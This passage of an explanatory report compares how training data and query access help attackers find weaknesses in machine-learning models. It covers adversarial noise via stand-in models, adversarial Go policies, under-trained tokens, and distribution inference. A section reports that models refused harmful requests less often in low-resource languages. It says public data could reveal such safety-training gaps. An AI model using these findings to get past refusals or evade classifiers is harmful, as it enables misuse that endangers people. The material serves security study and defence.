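Mahmood and colleagues tested how much queries help an attacker who already has training data. The target was an undefended image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In each test, the attacker trained a stand-in model and used it to add small noise to images. Attackers without queries trained the stand-in on the dataset's own labels. Attackers with queries used the target's answers as labels, both for the training images they had and for altered versions of those images.

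The table gives the results for the noise-finding method that worked best against this target.

| Training images the attacker had | Queries | Target's accuracy on the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 79.3% |
| 25% | yes | 59.7% |
| 50% | yes | 42.6% |
| 75% | yes | 39.2% |
| 100% | no | 38.4% |
| 100% | yes | 25.9% |

The target's accuracy on unaltered images was 92.8%. An attacker with all the training images and no query access did about as well as one with query access and three-quarters of the images. Giving the first attacker query access too lowered the target's accuracy by another 12.5 percentage points.

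The 1% row is a weak test of queries with almost no data, because starting with fewer images also means sending fewer queries. The attack labels its images over four rounds, so an attacker with all 50,000 training images sends at least 200,000 queries, while one who starts with 500 sends only a few thousand. Mahmood and colleagues also did not include query attacks that need no stand-in and gradually adjust a single image until the target misclassifies it.

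This experiment compares an attacker who has only data with one who has data and can also query the target, but it doesn't include an attacker who can only query. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) has the same limitation. Both of its attackers have a limited set of labeled examples from the target's training distribution. One can query the target, and the other, called "blind", can't. Both studies also concern small changes to ordinary inputs, not inputs that fall in gaps in the training data.

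### How much data does a stand-in need?

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) tested an attacker who can't query the target and has none of its training set, only about 20 pictures from two classes.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 pictures mostly memorizes them. When such a classifier was used as a stand-in for eight ImageNet classifiers, noise that fooled it left them with an average accuracy of 81.29%.

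Li and colleagues got much better results with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and produces a new image from that code. If the two classes were dogs and cats, the team would choose one picture of each and train the network to produce the chosen dog picture from any dog image and the chosen cat picture from any cat image. To do that, the network has to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The attacker then looks for noise that, when added to a dog image, makes the network's output less like the chosen dog and more like the chosen cat.

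A version of this method with 20 chosen pairs of pictures lowered the eight classifiers' average accuracy to 31.26%. A comparison attack, which used a stand-in (ResNet-50) trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets, lowered it to 36.26%. The first attack did better against every target except ResNet-152, whose design closely resembles ResNet-50's.

However, the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the attack with 20 pictures included an extra stage designed to improve transfer, while Li and colleagues describe only the basic method for the stand-in trained on the full data. The result therefore doesn't show that 20 pictures are better than the whole training set.

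The team also attacked Clarifai's commercial service for recognizing celebrities. When each pixel could change by up to 10% of the brightness range, stand-ins built from ten photographs lowered the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.40%. A face-recognition model trained on millions of images did about as well, lowering it to 14.29%. With a limit of 8%, the face-recognition model did clearly better, lowering accuracy to 21.85%, compared with 33.67% for the stand-ins.

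These results suggest that an attacker who adds small noise to inputs may gain little from having the exact training set, because a few related pictures can be enough to train a useful stand-in for the target model. The results don't suggest the same for attacks that exploit gaps in the training data, because an attacker can't tell from twenty pictures what is missing from a collection of 1.2 million, and a stand-in trained on those twenty doesn't have the same gaps as the target.

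### Do models trained on the same data make the same mistakes?

Even a stand-in trained on the full dataset may poorly predict what the target does with kinds of input missing from that data. For example, if a toll camera network's training set has no vans at night, training doesn't directly correct the network's answers for them. Two such networks can therefore fit the training data equally well and disagree about every van at night.

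D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. For example, the 100 versions of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained did about equally well on the standard test, but their scores on HANS varied widely.

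Those results are less discouraging for an attacker than they first appear. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, even the best of the 100 versions was wrong about a third of the time. If its errors on different sentences were independent, an attacker who tried ten of them would have about a 1.6% chance of failing on all ten. The failure rate varied between versions, which would matter more to an attacker with only one attempt, but all of them had the weakness.

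There is also evidence that different models share errors. In the pose tests by Alcorn and colleagues, YOLOv3 did far worse on the poses that Inception-v3 had missed than on those it had recognized, even though the two models were trained on different data. If their errors had been unrelated, YOLOv3 would have done about equally well on both sets of poses. However, some of the shared errors may come from poses that are hard for any observer.

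Models are probably more likely to share an error if a cue in the data points to the wrong answer. Most models trained on the toll camera's data would probably lean toward "car" for images taken in the dark. Without such a cue, some models might recognize a van with a roof load and others might not, depending on chance details of their training.

An attacker with the data could check this by training several stand-in models with different random starting weights. Suppose 18 of 20 stand-ins misread a van at night, but only eight misread a van with a roof load. Driving at night would then be the better choice, with a roughly 90% chance of success if the developers trained the camera in the same way. That estimate could be far too high if they used a different method, such as one designed to reduce worst-group error.

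### Searching with queries alone

An attacker with queries doesn't need such estimates, because the target's answers show whether an input works. Lowd and Meek prove in *Adversarial Learning* that queries guarantee a nearly optimal attack on classifiers that add up weights, including both spam filters they study.

The spammer starts with the spam message they want to send and any message that the filter accepts. The accepted message differs from the spam by some set of added and removed words. The spammer undoes any change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new change could replace. When neither step works any longer, any two remaining changes together do more than any single change could, so the spammer is using fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the number of words, so it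 stays manageable for a large vocabulary.

Neural networks have no such simple structure, but queries can still reveal serious weaknesses in them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than the strongest humans. They trained an adversary by having it play against KataGo, without using the games KataGo was trained on.

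The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move, so more search did not reliably prevent the mistake.

KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. A likely explanation is that such rings were rare in those games, or that KataGo rarely had to defend one against a serious attack. If so, the adversary found a gap in the training data without looking at it. Someone with all of KataGo's training games might easily have missed the gap, because they would first have had to think of counting rings of stones.

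The same weakness appeared in other programs. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the attack, played it without a computer's help, and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs. This is some of the strongest evidence that separately trained models can share a serious error. An attacker may therefore be able to find a weakness in a model that is easy to query and use it against one that is hard to query.

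Another kind of query search looks for patterns in a model's answers that an attacker can use for a different task. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) presents BADAAS, a tool that repurposes an image classifier by laying the same mask over every image and assigning new meanings to the model's answers. In one test, BADAAS used a digit classifier to tell the letters A and B apart, treating "4" as A and "8" as B, and was right 96.45% of the time.

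BADAAS finds the mask by genetic search. It starts with 32 random masks, each of which divides the image into regions and changes properties of those regions, such as brightness. It tries every mask on a sample of images and scores it by how strongly the model gives the desired answers, with a small penalty for complicated masks. It then keeps the best masks and combines and alters them to create the next generation.

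Cerreta and Costa then applied BADAAS to a public model from FalconsAI that detects sexual or violent images. With the right mask, the model's answers distinguished faces labeled "black" from faces labeled "white" with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy in three runs. For age and sex, accuracy was only 64–66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

BADAAS repurposes a model rather than making it fail at its own task, so it isn't an evasion attack. It is relevant to query access because Cerreta and Costa believe it works by finding biases already present in the model. In all 12 runs on the race task, the search linked white faces with the "unsafe" answer. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all 12 runs agreeing would have been about one in 2,000.

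The pattern suggests that FalconsAI's model responds differently to the two groups. But Cerreta and Costa acknowledge that it doesn't show the training data were biased. The model might be responding to something as simple as the brightness of the image. The method also worked with letters, so it can succeed without any social bias in the target.

The search requires many queries. In the FalconsAI test, each generation needs 32 × 800 = 25,600 queries, or about 26 million over 1,000 generations. Each run took about five hours on one desktop computer. Through an online service that accepted ten queries a second, the same search would take about a month.

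BADAAS also needs more than queries. The FalconsAI test used 7,000 labeled faces to evolve the masks. The tool first maps which parts of an image most affect the model's output, using an algorithm that normally requires the model's gradients. Cerreta and Costa don't explain how an attacker would make this map with queries alone.

### Combining data and queries

An attacker can use queries to check whether an input makes the model fail, but knowing the training data helps them choose which inputs to try. In the earlier toll plaza example, vans at night make up 1% of the traffic, and the camera misreads 60% of them and 2% of everything else. If an attacker queries the model with photographs of randomly chosen passing vehicles, they will need about 167 on average to get one misread van at night. They might still not notice the pattern, because about three-quarters of the errors they see will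 involve other vehicles. Someone who knows that the training set has no vans at night can test that case first and will need fewer than two photographs on average to get a misread.

The attacker might still waste queries on gaps that don't make the model fail. But if testing a gap takes five photographs on average, testing 50 gaps takes only 250 queries. The searches against the spam filters and FalconsAI's model all needed far more, although they had different goals. No experiment described here measures how many queries a list of gaps would save.

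Researchers have suggested or tested similar combinations for cues and small noise. Lowd and Meek suggest searching only the words with the best and worst frequency ratios, which would save queries but might miss a few good words. In *Adversarial Learning*, they report that searching a reduced set of words, such as the 1,000 most common, worked almost as well as searching 23,000.

For image classifiers, Suya and colleagues describe "hybrid" attacks that combine a stand-in with queries. Some start the query search from an image that fools the stand-in, or use the stand-in to decide which changes to try. Others use the target's answers to improve the stand-in. The gain can be large enough to change which attack looks best. A later paper had claimed to outperform an older query attack, but that claim no longer held once Suya and colleagues added stand-ins to the older attack.

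Adding queries doesn't always help the attacker, however. BUZz, one of the defenses Mahmood and colleagues tested, rejects an image when several differently trained classifiers disagree about it. With eight classifiers, it resisted 89.2% of the altered images from an attacker who had only the training data and 92.6% from one who also had queries. A rejected query gives the attacker no label for training the stand-in model.

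### Being noticed

Queries can also expose the attacker. Suya and colleagues note that services may limit queries or charge for them, and that attackers may send few to avoid suspicion. Cerreta and Costa think that a defense that looks for large numbers of similar queries could make BADAAS harder to use, though they didn't test one. Attackers who can run the model on their own computer avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues could do so because KataGo is open source.

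An attacker who uses only the training data, and never queries the model, gives the model's owner nothing to notice before the real attempt, but that attempt is also the first test. If the Marines' disguises had failed against DARPA's detector, the Marines would have found out only when it detected them. A spammer loses almost nothing when one message fails, but a single failure may end an intruder's attack.

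### After the model is retrained

Developers often retrain their models, which can undo an attack. Lowd and Meek tested this with the word lists that spammers had found by queries. They added up to 100 of the words to each spam message, stopping as soon as the filter let it through. This reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 62.5% and 99.9%, depending on the filter and the list.

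Lowd and Meek then retrained each filter with 5,000 more messages, including spam disguised in this way. On new messages with the same disguise, the retrained filters blocked almost as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more. Lowd and Meek call this study preliminary, and it tested only the old word lists. A real spammer could query the retrained filter to look for other words.

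The Go attack has been harder to eliminate. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training data, but researchers then adapted an earlier adversary to the new version. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the adapted adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move.

The developers added more training positions in February 2024. Another adapted adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The adversaries won less often than the original one had, so retraining helped, and the researchers had to train against each new version to keep the attack working.

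These attacks relied on queries, and no comparable experiment has tracked a gap in the training data across several versions of a model. If the developers retrain on the same data, the gap will remain, although the new model may handle it differently. Adding a few of the missing cases may not fix the failures, as Alcorn and colleagues found when they retrained AlexNet on unusual poses. An attacker who can see the new dataset can check whether the developers have added the missing cases, but only a query or an attempted attack will show whether the new model gets them right.

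The table compares the three kinds of attackers. The entries about gaps are partly inference, because most of the experiments used cues or small noise.

| | Data only | Queries only | Data and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Training examples or detailed statistics | A way to test the model, and some inputs to start from | Both |
| Certainty before the attempt | Complete for a few simple models with known settings; otherwise an estimate from stand-ins | High for inputs tested on the current version | High, with a better idea of which inputs to test |
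| Exposure to detection | None before the attempt | Thousands to millions of queries in the searches described here | Possibly only a few queries |
| Main cost | Obtaining the data and training stand-ins | Sending the queries | Obtaining the data, with fewer queries |
| Survival after retraining | The gap remains until developers fill it, but the new model may handle it correctly | Known inputs may stop working, so the attacker has to search again | The attacker can retest known gaps first |

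## What do the statistics of training text reveal about language models?

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on trillions of words. Unlike the toll camera's 1,000 photographs, this text doesn't fit in a small table and nobody has labeled it with attributes, so an attacker has to search the text itself to find a gap.

Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining uses most of the data, largely text from the web. Mid-training continues with a smaller selection, often richer in mathematics and code. Post-training uses sample conversations, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. A subject can be common in one stage's data and missing from another's.

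### Counting phrases in trillions of words

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Counting phrases by listing each one with its frequency produces enormous lists. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the five-token phrases in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. A list of longer phrases would take up far more space.

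Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which sorts a text's suffixes alphabetically. The text "aabaca" has six suffixes, one starting at each letter and running to the end. In alphabetical order they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Every occurrence of a phrase begins one of the suffixes, so sorting puts all its occurrences next to each other. The letter "a" begins the first four entries, so it occurs four times. The pair "ab" begins only one. The pair "ad" would fall between aca and baca, but no entry there begins with it, so its count is zero.

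The array stores only the position where each suffix starts. To count a phrase, the engine repeatedly halves the sorted list to find the first and last suffixes that begin with that phrase. The number of entries from the first to the last is the count. With 1.4 trillion positions, finding each end takes about 40 halvings. Building the index for that collection took about two days on one machine and 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting a phrase of any length then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The team indexed four public collections with a total of 5 trillion tokens and put the search on a public website.

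Infini-gram can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of phrases, so researchers can use it to search for missing pairs like those in coverage analysis. For example, a collection might have thousands of documents about a drug and thousands about a rare disease, but none that mentions both.

A count of zero is weaker evidence of a gap in text than in the toll camera's table, because most long phrases are new. Liu and colleagues took passages from outside a 360-billion-token collection and, for each token, found the longest run of text just before it that also appeared in the collection. Half of these runs were no more than six tokens long. Language models handle new wording constantly, so an attacker learns little from the absence of an exact sentence. It is more useful to count mentions of a person, or documents that mention two things together, though a search for names misses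 nicknames, misspellings and translations.

Searches can also show that a model was probably trained on test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more recent search engine and reports finding questions from widely used benchmarks in web collections. If a model was trained on those collections, its scores may overstate how well it knows the subject, and an attacker who found the copied questions would know which scores to distrust.

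*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends infini-gram to find the stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches and shows up to ten documents for each. This took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. One of the models it covers, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Post-training accounts for 1.6 billion of those tokens, less than 0.04%, so a person could examine that part much more closely than the rest.

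The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes a model that gave the wrong date for its own knowledge cutoff. OLMoTrace found the mistake in examples used for fine-tuning. An attacker could look for other false statements in such data and ask the model about them, which would exploit errors in the data rather than gaps.

OLMoTrace's developers point out that a match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. An answer without a match may still come from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program breaks the program's long matches into short, common ones, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first.

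### Which models have public training data?

The developers of the best-known models keep their training data private. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published neither the weights nor the training data for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 3. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published the weights of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4, but not the training data.

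The list contains no notable model with public training data but secret weights. Anyone who can read a language model's full training data can therefore usually download the model and query it without limit. An attacker who has the data but cannot query the model, like those in the image experiments, would mainly be targeting a product that a company built from an open model and altered privately.

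The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, publishes some of the most complete model releases. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the data for every stage of training its November 2025 models are public, including the reinforcement learning data. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 released improved versions as Olmo 3.1 that December. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), breaks down the 100 billion tokens of mid-training data by source. For example, a collection of general reasoning examples makes up 1.87%.

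Switzerland's Apertus models are also fully open. *Apertus*, the paper on the original version, describes training on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in about 1,800 languages. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, added 4 trillion tokens of training for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

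The Apertus developers also trained the original models in a way that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall. If Feldman is right that models need to memorize rare examples, this could make Apertus worse on rare facts than we would expect from its training data. The developers report that Apertus still performed as well on standard tasks, but those tasks may require few rare facts.

K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, is much larger, with up to 375 billion parameters. The institute released the models on September 3, 2026, but Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing the next day. By November, the paper *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) listed the pretraining data among the released materials, but its summary did not mention post-training data. Four of the six models share a pretraining collection of 22 trillion tokens.

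Smaller projects have released data too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers published their data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. Other releases are incomplete. Zingg and colleagues count Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, although Nvidia withheld some data that it had no right to redistribute. Some developers publish only links, and the linked pages can change or disappear.

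An attacker also can't be sure that the model was trained on the published data. Few organizations could afford to retrain the model to check, and retraining would not reproduce the exact weights. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders have no practical way to verify that published weights came from published data.

Developers may release complete training data without useful statistics about it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for openness about pretraining. Of the 14 releases in their most open group, none met the criterion for reporting the mix of languages, and only three met the criterion for reporting the mix of subjects. All 14 gave enough access to the data for reproduction, so an outsider could calculate both mixes.

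When a model's training data is secret, published statistics about it may be all that an attacker has, and the developer can stop publishing them with the next version. Only two of the 41 releases met the language criterion. One was Meta's Llama 2, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not meet it. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found 38 cases where the later release no longer met a criterion and 28 where it newly met one.

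### Do rare subjects produce more errors?

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do worse on rare terms. They gave arithmetic and unit-conversion problems to GPT-style models trained on the Pile, one of the collections that infini-gram covers, and counted how often each problem's terms appeared there. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher on problems with the most common tenth of terms than on problems with the rarest tenth.

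A model that had learned a general method for multiplication shouldn't depend so heavily on which numbers it saw most often in training. But common numbers are often small or round, which can make the arithmetic easier, so the correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show how much of the difference in accuracy came from frequency itself.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the cause in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each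 tenfold increase.

Kandpal and colleagues then deleted the relevant documents for some questions and trained another model on what remained. Its accuracy on those questions fell. The questions were the same, so the drop can't be due to any tendency for easy questions to concern famous people.

Errors can also depend on how likely the correct answer is as text. In one test in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

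McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. The formula (9/5)x + 32 is common on the web because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A similar formula with other numbers is no harder to calculate, but GPT-4 did worse on it. The team did not have GPT-4's training data. They reasoned from what should be easy for a system that predicts web text, and used other models and public text to estimate what was common.

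Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that handle images, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected about 4,000 concepts, such as animals and objects, from standard tests. They then counted how often each concept appeared in five public collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including versions of CLIP. Performance followed a rule of the form

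accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b are constants for the model and the test. If b were 10 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points, and so would going from 100,000 to a million. The rule still held when the team accounted for how closely the test images resembled the training images.

They then used the counts to build a test called Let It Wag!, with images of 290 of the rarest concepts. Models scored well below their usual results on ImageNet. Like HANS, the set of sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote to contradict a shortcut, this test came from studying data rather than from collecting a model's mistakes. The result supports the idea that an attacker could use frequency counts to pick inputs that are likely to make a model fail, although some rare concepts may be harder for other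 reasons, such as closely resembling a common one.

### What larger models, reasoning and search have changed

Larger models can learn from rarer examples. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and a form of addition, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models reliably learned the tasks when examples were rare.

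They attribute this to common tasks, which keep overwriting what a small model has learned about rare ones. Each rare example shifts the weights slightly, and training on common text then erases most of that change before the next rare example. A large model masters the common tasks sooner, and training on them then changes its weights less. In a separate experiment, the team kept the number of rare examples the same but spaced them further apart, and narrow models forgot more between them.

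A count of training examples gives an attacker only limited evidence of whether a model will fail. Thirty examples might be plenty for one model and too few for another, and even two models of the same size could differ if their developers put the same data in a different order. Kandpal and colleagues found that even the largest models they studied had trouble with rare facts, and they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest ones well.

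Training models to reason step by step has helped more with calculation than with knowledge. A comparison in The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* includes AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known people and things.

| Model (2025) | AIME 2024 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 |
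| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 70.3 | 26.7 |
| Olmo 3-Think 32B | 76.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking | 86.3 | 32.2 |

Gemma is the only one of the five without special training for long reasoning. The other four scored more than 40 points higher in mathematics but about the same on PopQA. The models differ in other ways too, but the reasoning training could explain this pattern. A model can work out a multiplication it has never seen step by step, but it can't use reasoning to recover an obscure person's birthplace that it never learned. An attacker who relied on Razeghi and colleagues' results would probably find few errors in these models' simple arithmetic.

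McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning steps, when the task or the answer was likely.

Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question, can fill in missing facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that it made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents. Products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use retrieval. An attacker targeting them needs a fact that is rare in the training data and that the search also fails to find. The attacker can't tell from the training data alone whether the search will find it.

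### Tokens that the model hardly saw

Some gaps come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A username that appears thousands of times in the sample may get its own token.

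The developers may then train the model on different text. If they filtered out the pages with that username, the token hardly ever appears in that text. Training barely adjusts its embedding, so the rest of the network receives something close to noise whenever the token appears in a prompt. Researchers call such a token under-trained.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made the problem widely known in 2023 with a blog post about "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat the username, the models produced unrelated words, evasive replies or insults.

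Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically. They check the vocabulary for tokens that ordinary text could never produce, then look for embeddings that are unusually small or that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then ask the model to repeat each suspect token. If it can't, the token is probably under-trained. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, though only as a small share of each vocabulary.

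Under-trained tokens waste space in the vocabulary and can cause garbled or unrelated output. They rarely affect ordinary users, because little text contains them. An attacker could use them to disrupt a program that passes unfiltered text to a model. However, the resulting errors are hard to control, and an evasion attack usually needs a particular wrong answer.

Land and Bartolo's method needs the model's weights but not its training data. Someone with the data could find candidate tokens more directly, by running the tokenizer over the text and counting how often each token appears. Developers publish model weights much more often than training data, so using the weights will usually be easier.

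### Languages missing from safety training

A model can learn to use a language in pretraining but see few post-training examples in that language that teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 the same harmful questions in different languages. The models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training text as in those with a lot.

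That figure applies to models from 2023. Developers have since had time to add safety examples in more languages, but a 2026 review by Zingg and colleagues still lists weaker safety in such languages as a known problem. They think this is probably because a model may have learned a language well enough to answer in it but not well enough to detect that a request is harmful. They cite evidence that models use largely the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably outside English.

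The safety gap between languages seems to come mainly from pretraining, although studies have also found that safety examples in more languages reduce it. People who want to misuse a model may therefore meet weaker refusals in languages that its developers neglected. The gap also affects people who ask a question in their own language, about medicine for example, and receive a dangerous answer.

Zingg and colleagues note that public training data would show which languages are rare in pretraining and which are underrepresented in safety training, which would save an attacker some effort. They cite no experiment that measures how much effort. The data would be equally useful to developers, who could see which languages need more safety examples.

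### What could an attacker guess without the data?

An attacker can know without seeing the training data that small languages are rare online, that a village mayor appears in fewer documents than a president, and that a model can't have learned about events after its training ended. Such guesses are often good enough. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted several of GPT-4's weaknesses without its training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts rare in one of their five image collections tended to be rare in the others too, so an attacker could often substitute a public collection for a private one.

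Public text collections may become less reliable substitutes for a model's actual training data as developers train on more text written by other models. According to Xing, the K2-Horizon team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of such text for pretraining. Developers choose what this text covers, so they could generate millions of examples of a task that rarely appears on the web. An outsider who judged by the web would then wrongly expect the model to be weak at that task.

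Access to the actual data helps most with details that nobody would guess. People can't tell from a language's presence online whether a developer included it in safety training, or from an ordinary username that it has its own token. Of two equally obscure drugs, one might appear in 5 documents and the other in 5,000 because one large website covers only the second. In November 2026, Ai2 reported that independent researchers had used its open releases to find gaps in a model's medical knowledge, among other problems.

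Guessing is practical even for details like these when the model is open, because someone could run it on their own computer and test it on thousands of obscure drugs without reading any of the training data.

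## Does keeping the dataset secret protect the model?

Keeping a training set secret prevents attackers from searching the data for gaps, which is the easiest way to find them. Attackers can still try to infer the set's contents from what the developer releases, such as the model's answers, its tokenizer, and the summaries some laws require. These sources mostly reveal broad proportions, such as the share of women or of Chinese text, and seldom the narrow combinations that coverage analysis finds.

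### Inferring a proportion from the model's answers

Distribution inference means working out overall properties of a hidden training set from the trained model. Anshuman Suri and David Evans defined it as a game, and *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used that definition to compare several attacks.

Both players, the developer and the attacker, know the general population D, such as census records, and two ways of selecting from it, G₀ and G₁. For example, G₀ might select equal numbers of women and men, while G₁ selects 20% women. The developer secretly picks one, uses it to draw a training set and trains a model. The attacker, who has other records from D and some access to the model, has to identify the developer's choice, which a random guess would get right half the time.

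To do better, the attacker trains many models on each kind of selection. These are called shadow models, and they show how each mix of data affects a model's answers. The attacker then gives the same inputs to the target and to the shadow models and checks which group the target resembles more. The strongest attack that queries the model measures the difference between a shadow model N and the target M as

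D(N ‖ M) = average over inputs x of Σ N(x)_c · ln [ N(x)_c / M(x)_c ], summed over the classes c,

where N(x)_c and M(x)_c are the probabilities that the two models give to class c. The result is zero if the models always agree.

Suppose the target model gives one person a 62% chance of having a high income. A shadow model trained on equal numbers of women and men gives 70%, and one trained on 20% women gives 60%. The KL divergences between their predictions and the target's are 0.014 and 0.001, so this person's record suggests that the target was trained on 20% women. The attack averages over many records and then votes across pairs of shadow models.

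With 50 shadow models for each selection, the attack distinguished census data that was 50% women from census data that was 20% women with 89.8% accuracy. For the same two proportions, its accuracy was 99.9% for the sex of patients in hand X-rays, but only 56.8% for wavy hair in photographs of celebrities.

Suri and colleagues convert these accuracies into the minimum number of training records an attacker would need to see to do equally well. For the census result, that number is about two. This is a lower bound. By direct calculation, someone who drew records at random and counted the women would need about 15 to be right that often. Either way, the attack reveals only as much as a small number of records would.

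Seeing 15 random images from the toll camera's training set would hardly help the van driver, who needs to find out that none of the 1,000 images show a van at night. The set includes 70 images of vans and 220 night scenes, so if the two were independent, about 15 images would show vans at night. But even if the set did contain 15 such images, a random sample of 15 would have an 80% chance of including none of them.

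The attacker in the game also starts with the two candidate mixes, while the driver would first have to think of vans at night. An attacker needs data that match the underlying population, which Suri and colleagues call a strong assumption that often won't hold. Across a range of proportions in the census data, average accuracy fell from 82.5% when the shadow models were the same kind of neural network as the target to 69.7% when they were random forests, a simpler kind of model.

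An attacker who could meet all these conditions for the toll camera would have query access and a collection of photographs of vans at night. They could just send the camera the photographs and see whether it misreads them.

Developers can hide a proportion in their training data if they know which one to hide. Deleting records until the training set was balanced lowered the attack's average accuracy on the census data from 82.5% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose to 80.4% when the attacker prepared the shadow models' data in the same way. Differential privacy is less suitable because it protects individual records, not overall proportions. Developers who knew that their data had no vans at night would do better to add examples than to hide the gap.

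### Detecting that a group is missing

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) uses similar methods to help outsiders check whether a secret dataset underrepresents a group. The auditor trains a shadow model on balanced data, then trains a second model to distinguish the shadow model from the audited model by their accuracy. If the second model does this much better on one group's records than on the other's, the audited model's training data may have been unbalanced. To learn how large a difference can arise by chance, the auditor repeats the comparison with models known to have balanced training data.

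The table shows the results for a model that predicts income. Juarez and colleagues set the audit to give a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Men in the training data | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Imbalance detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 98% |
| 90% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 41% |
| 70% | 76.7% | 80.3% | 24% |
| 60% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 15% |

Queries alone can reveal that a whole group is missing from the training data, but they are unreliable for detecting a moderate imbalance. The gap in the first row would also be useless to an attacker, because the model was almost as accurate on women as on men even though its training data contained no women's records.

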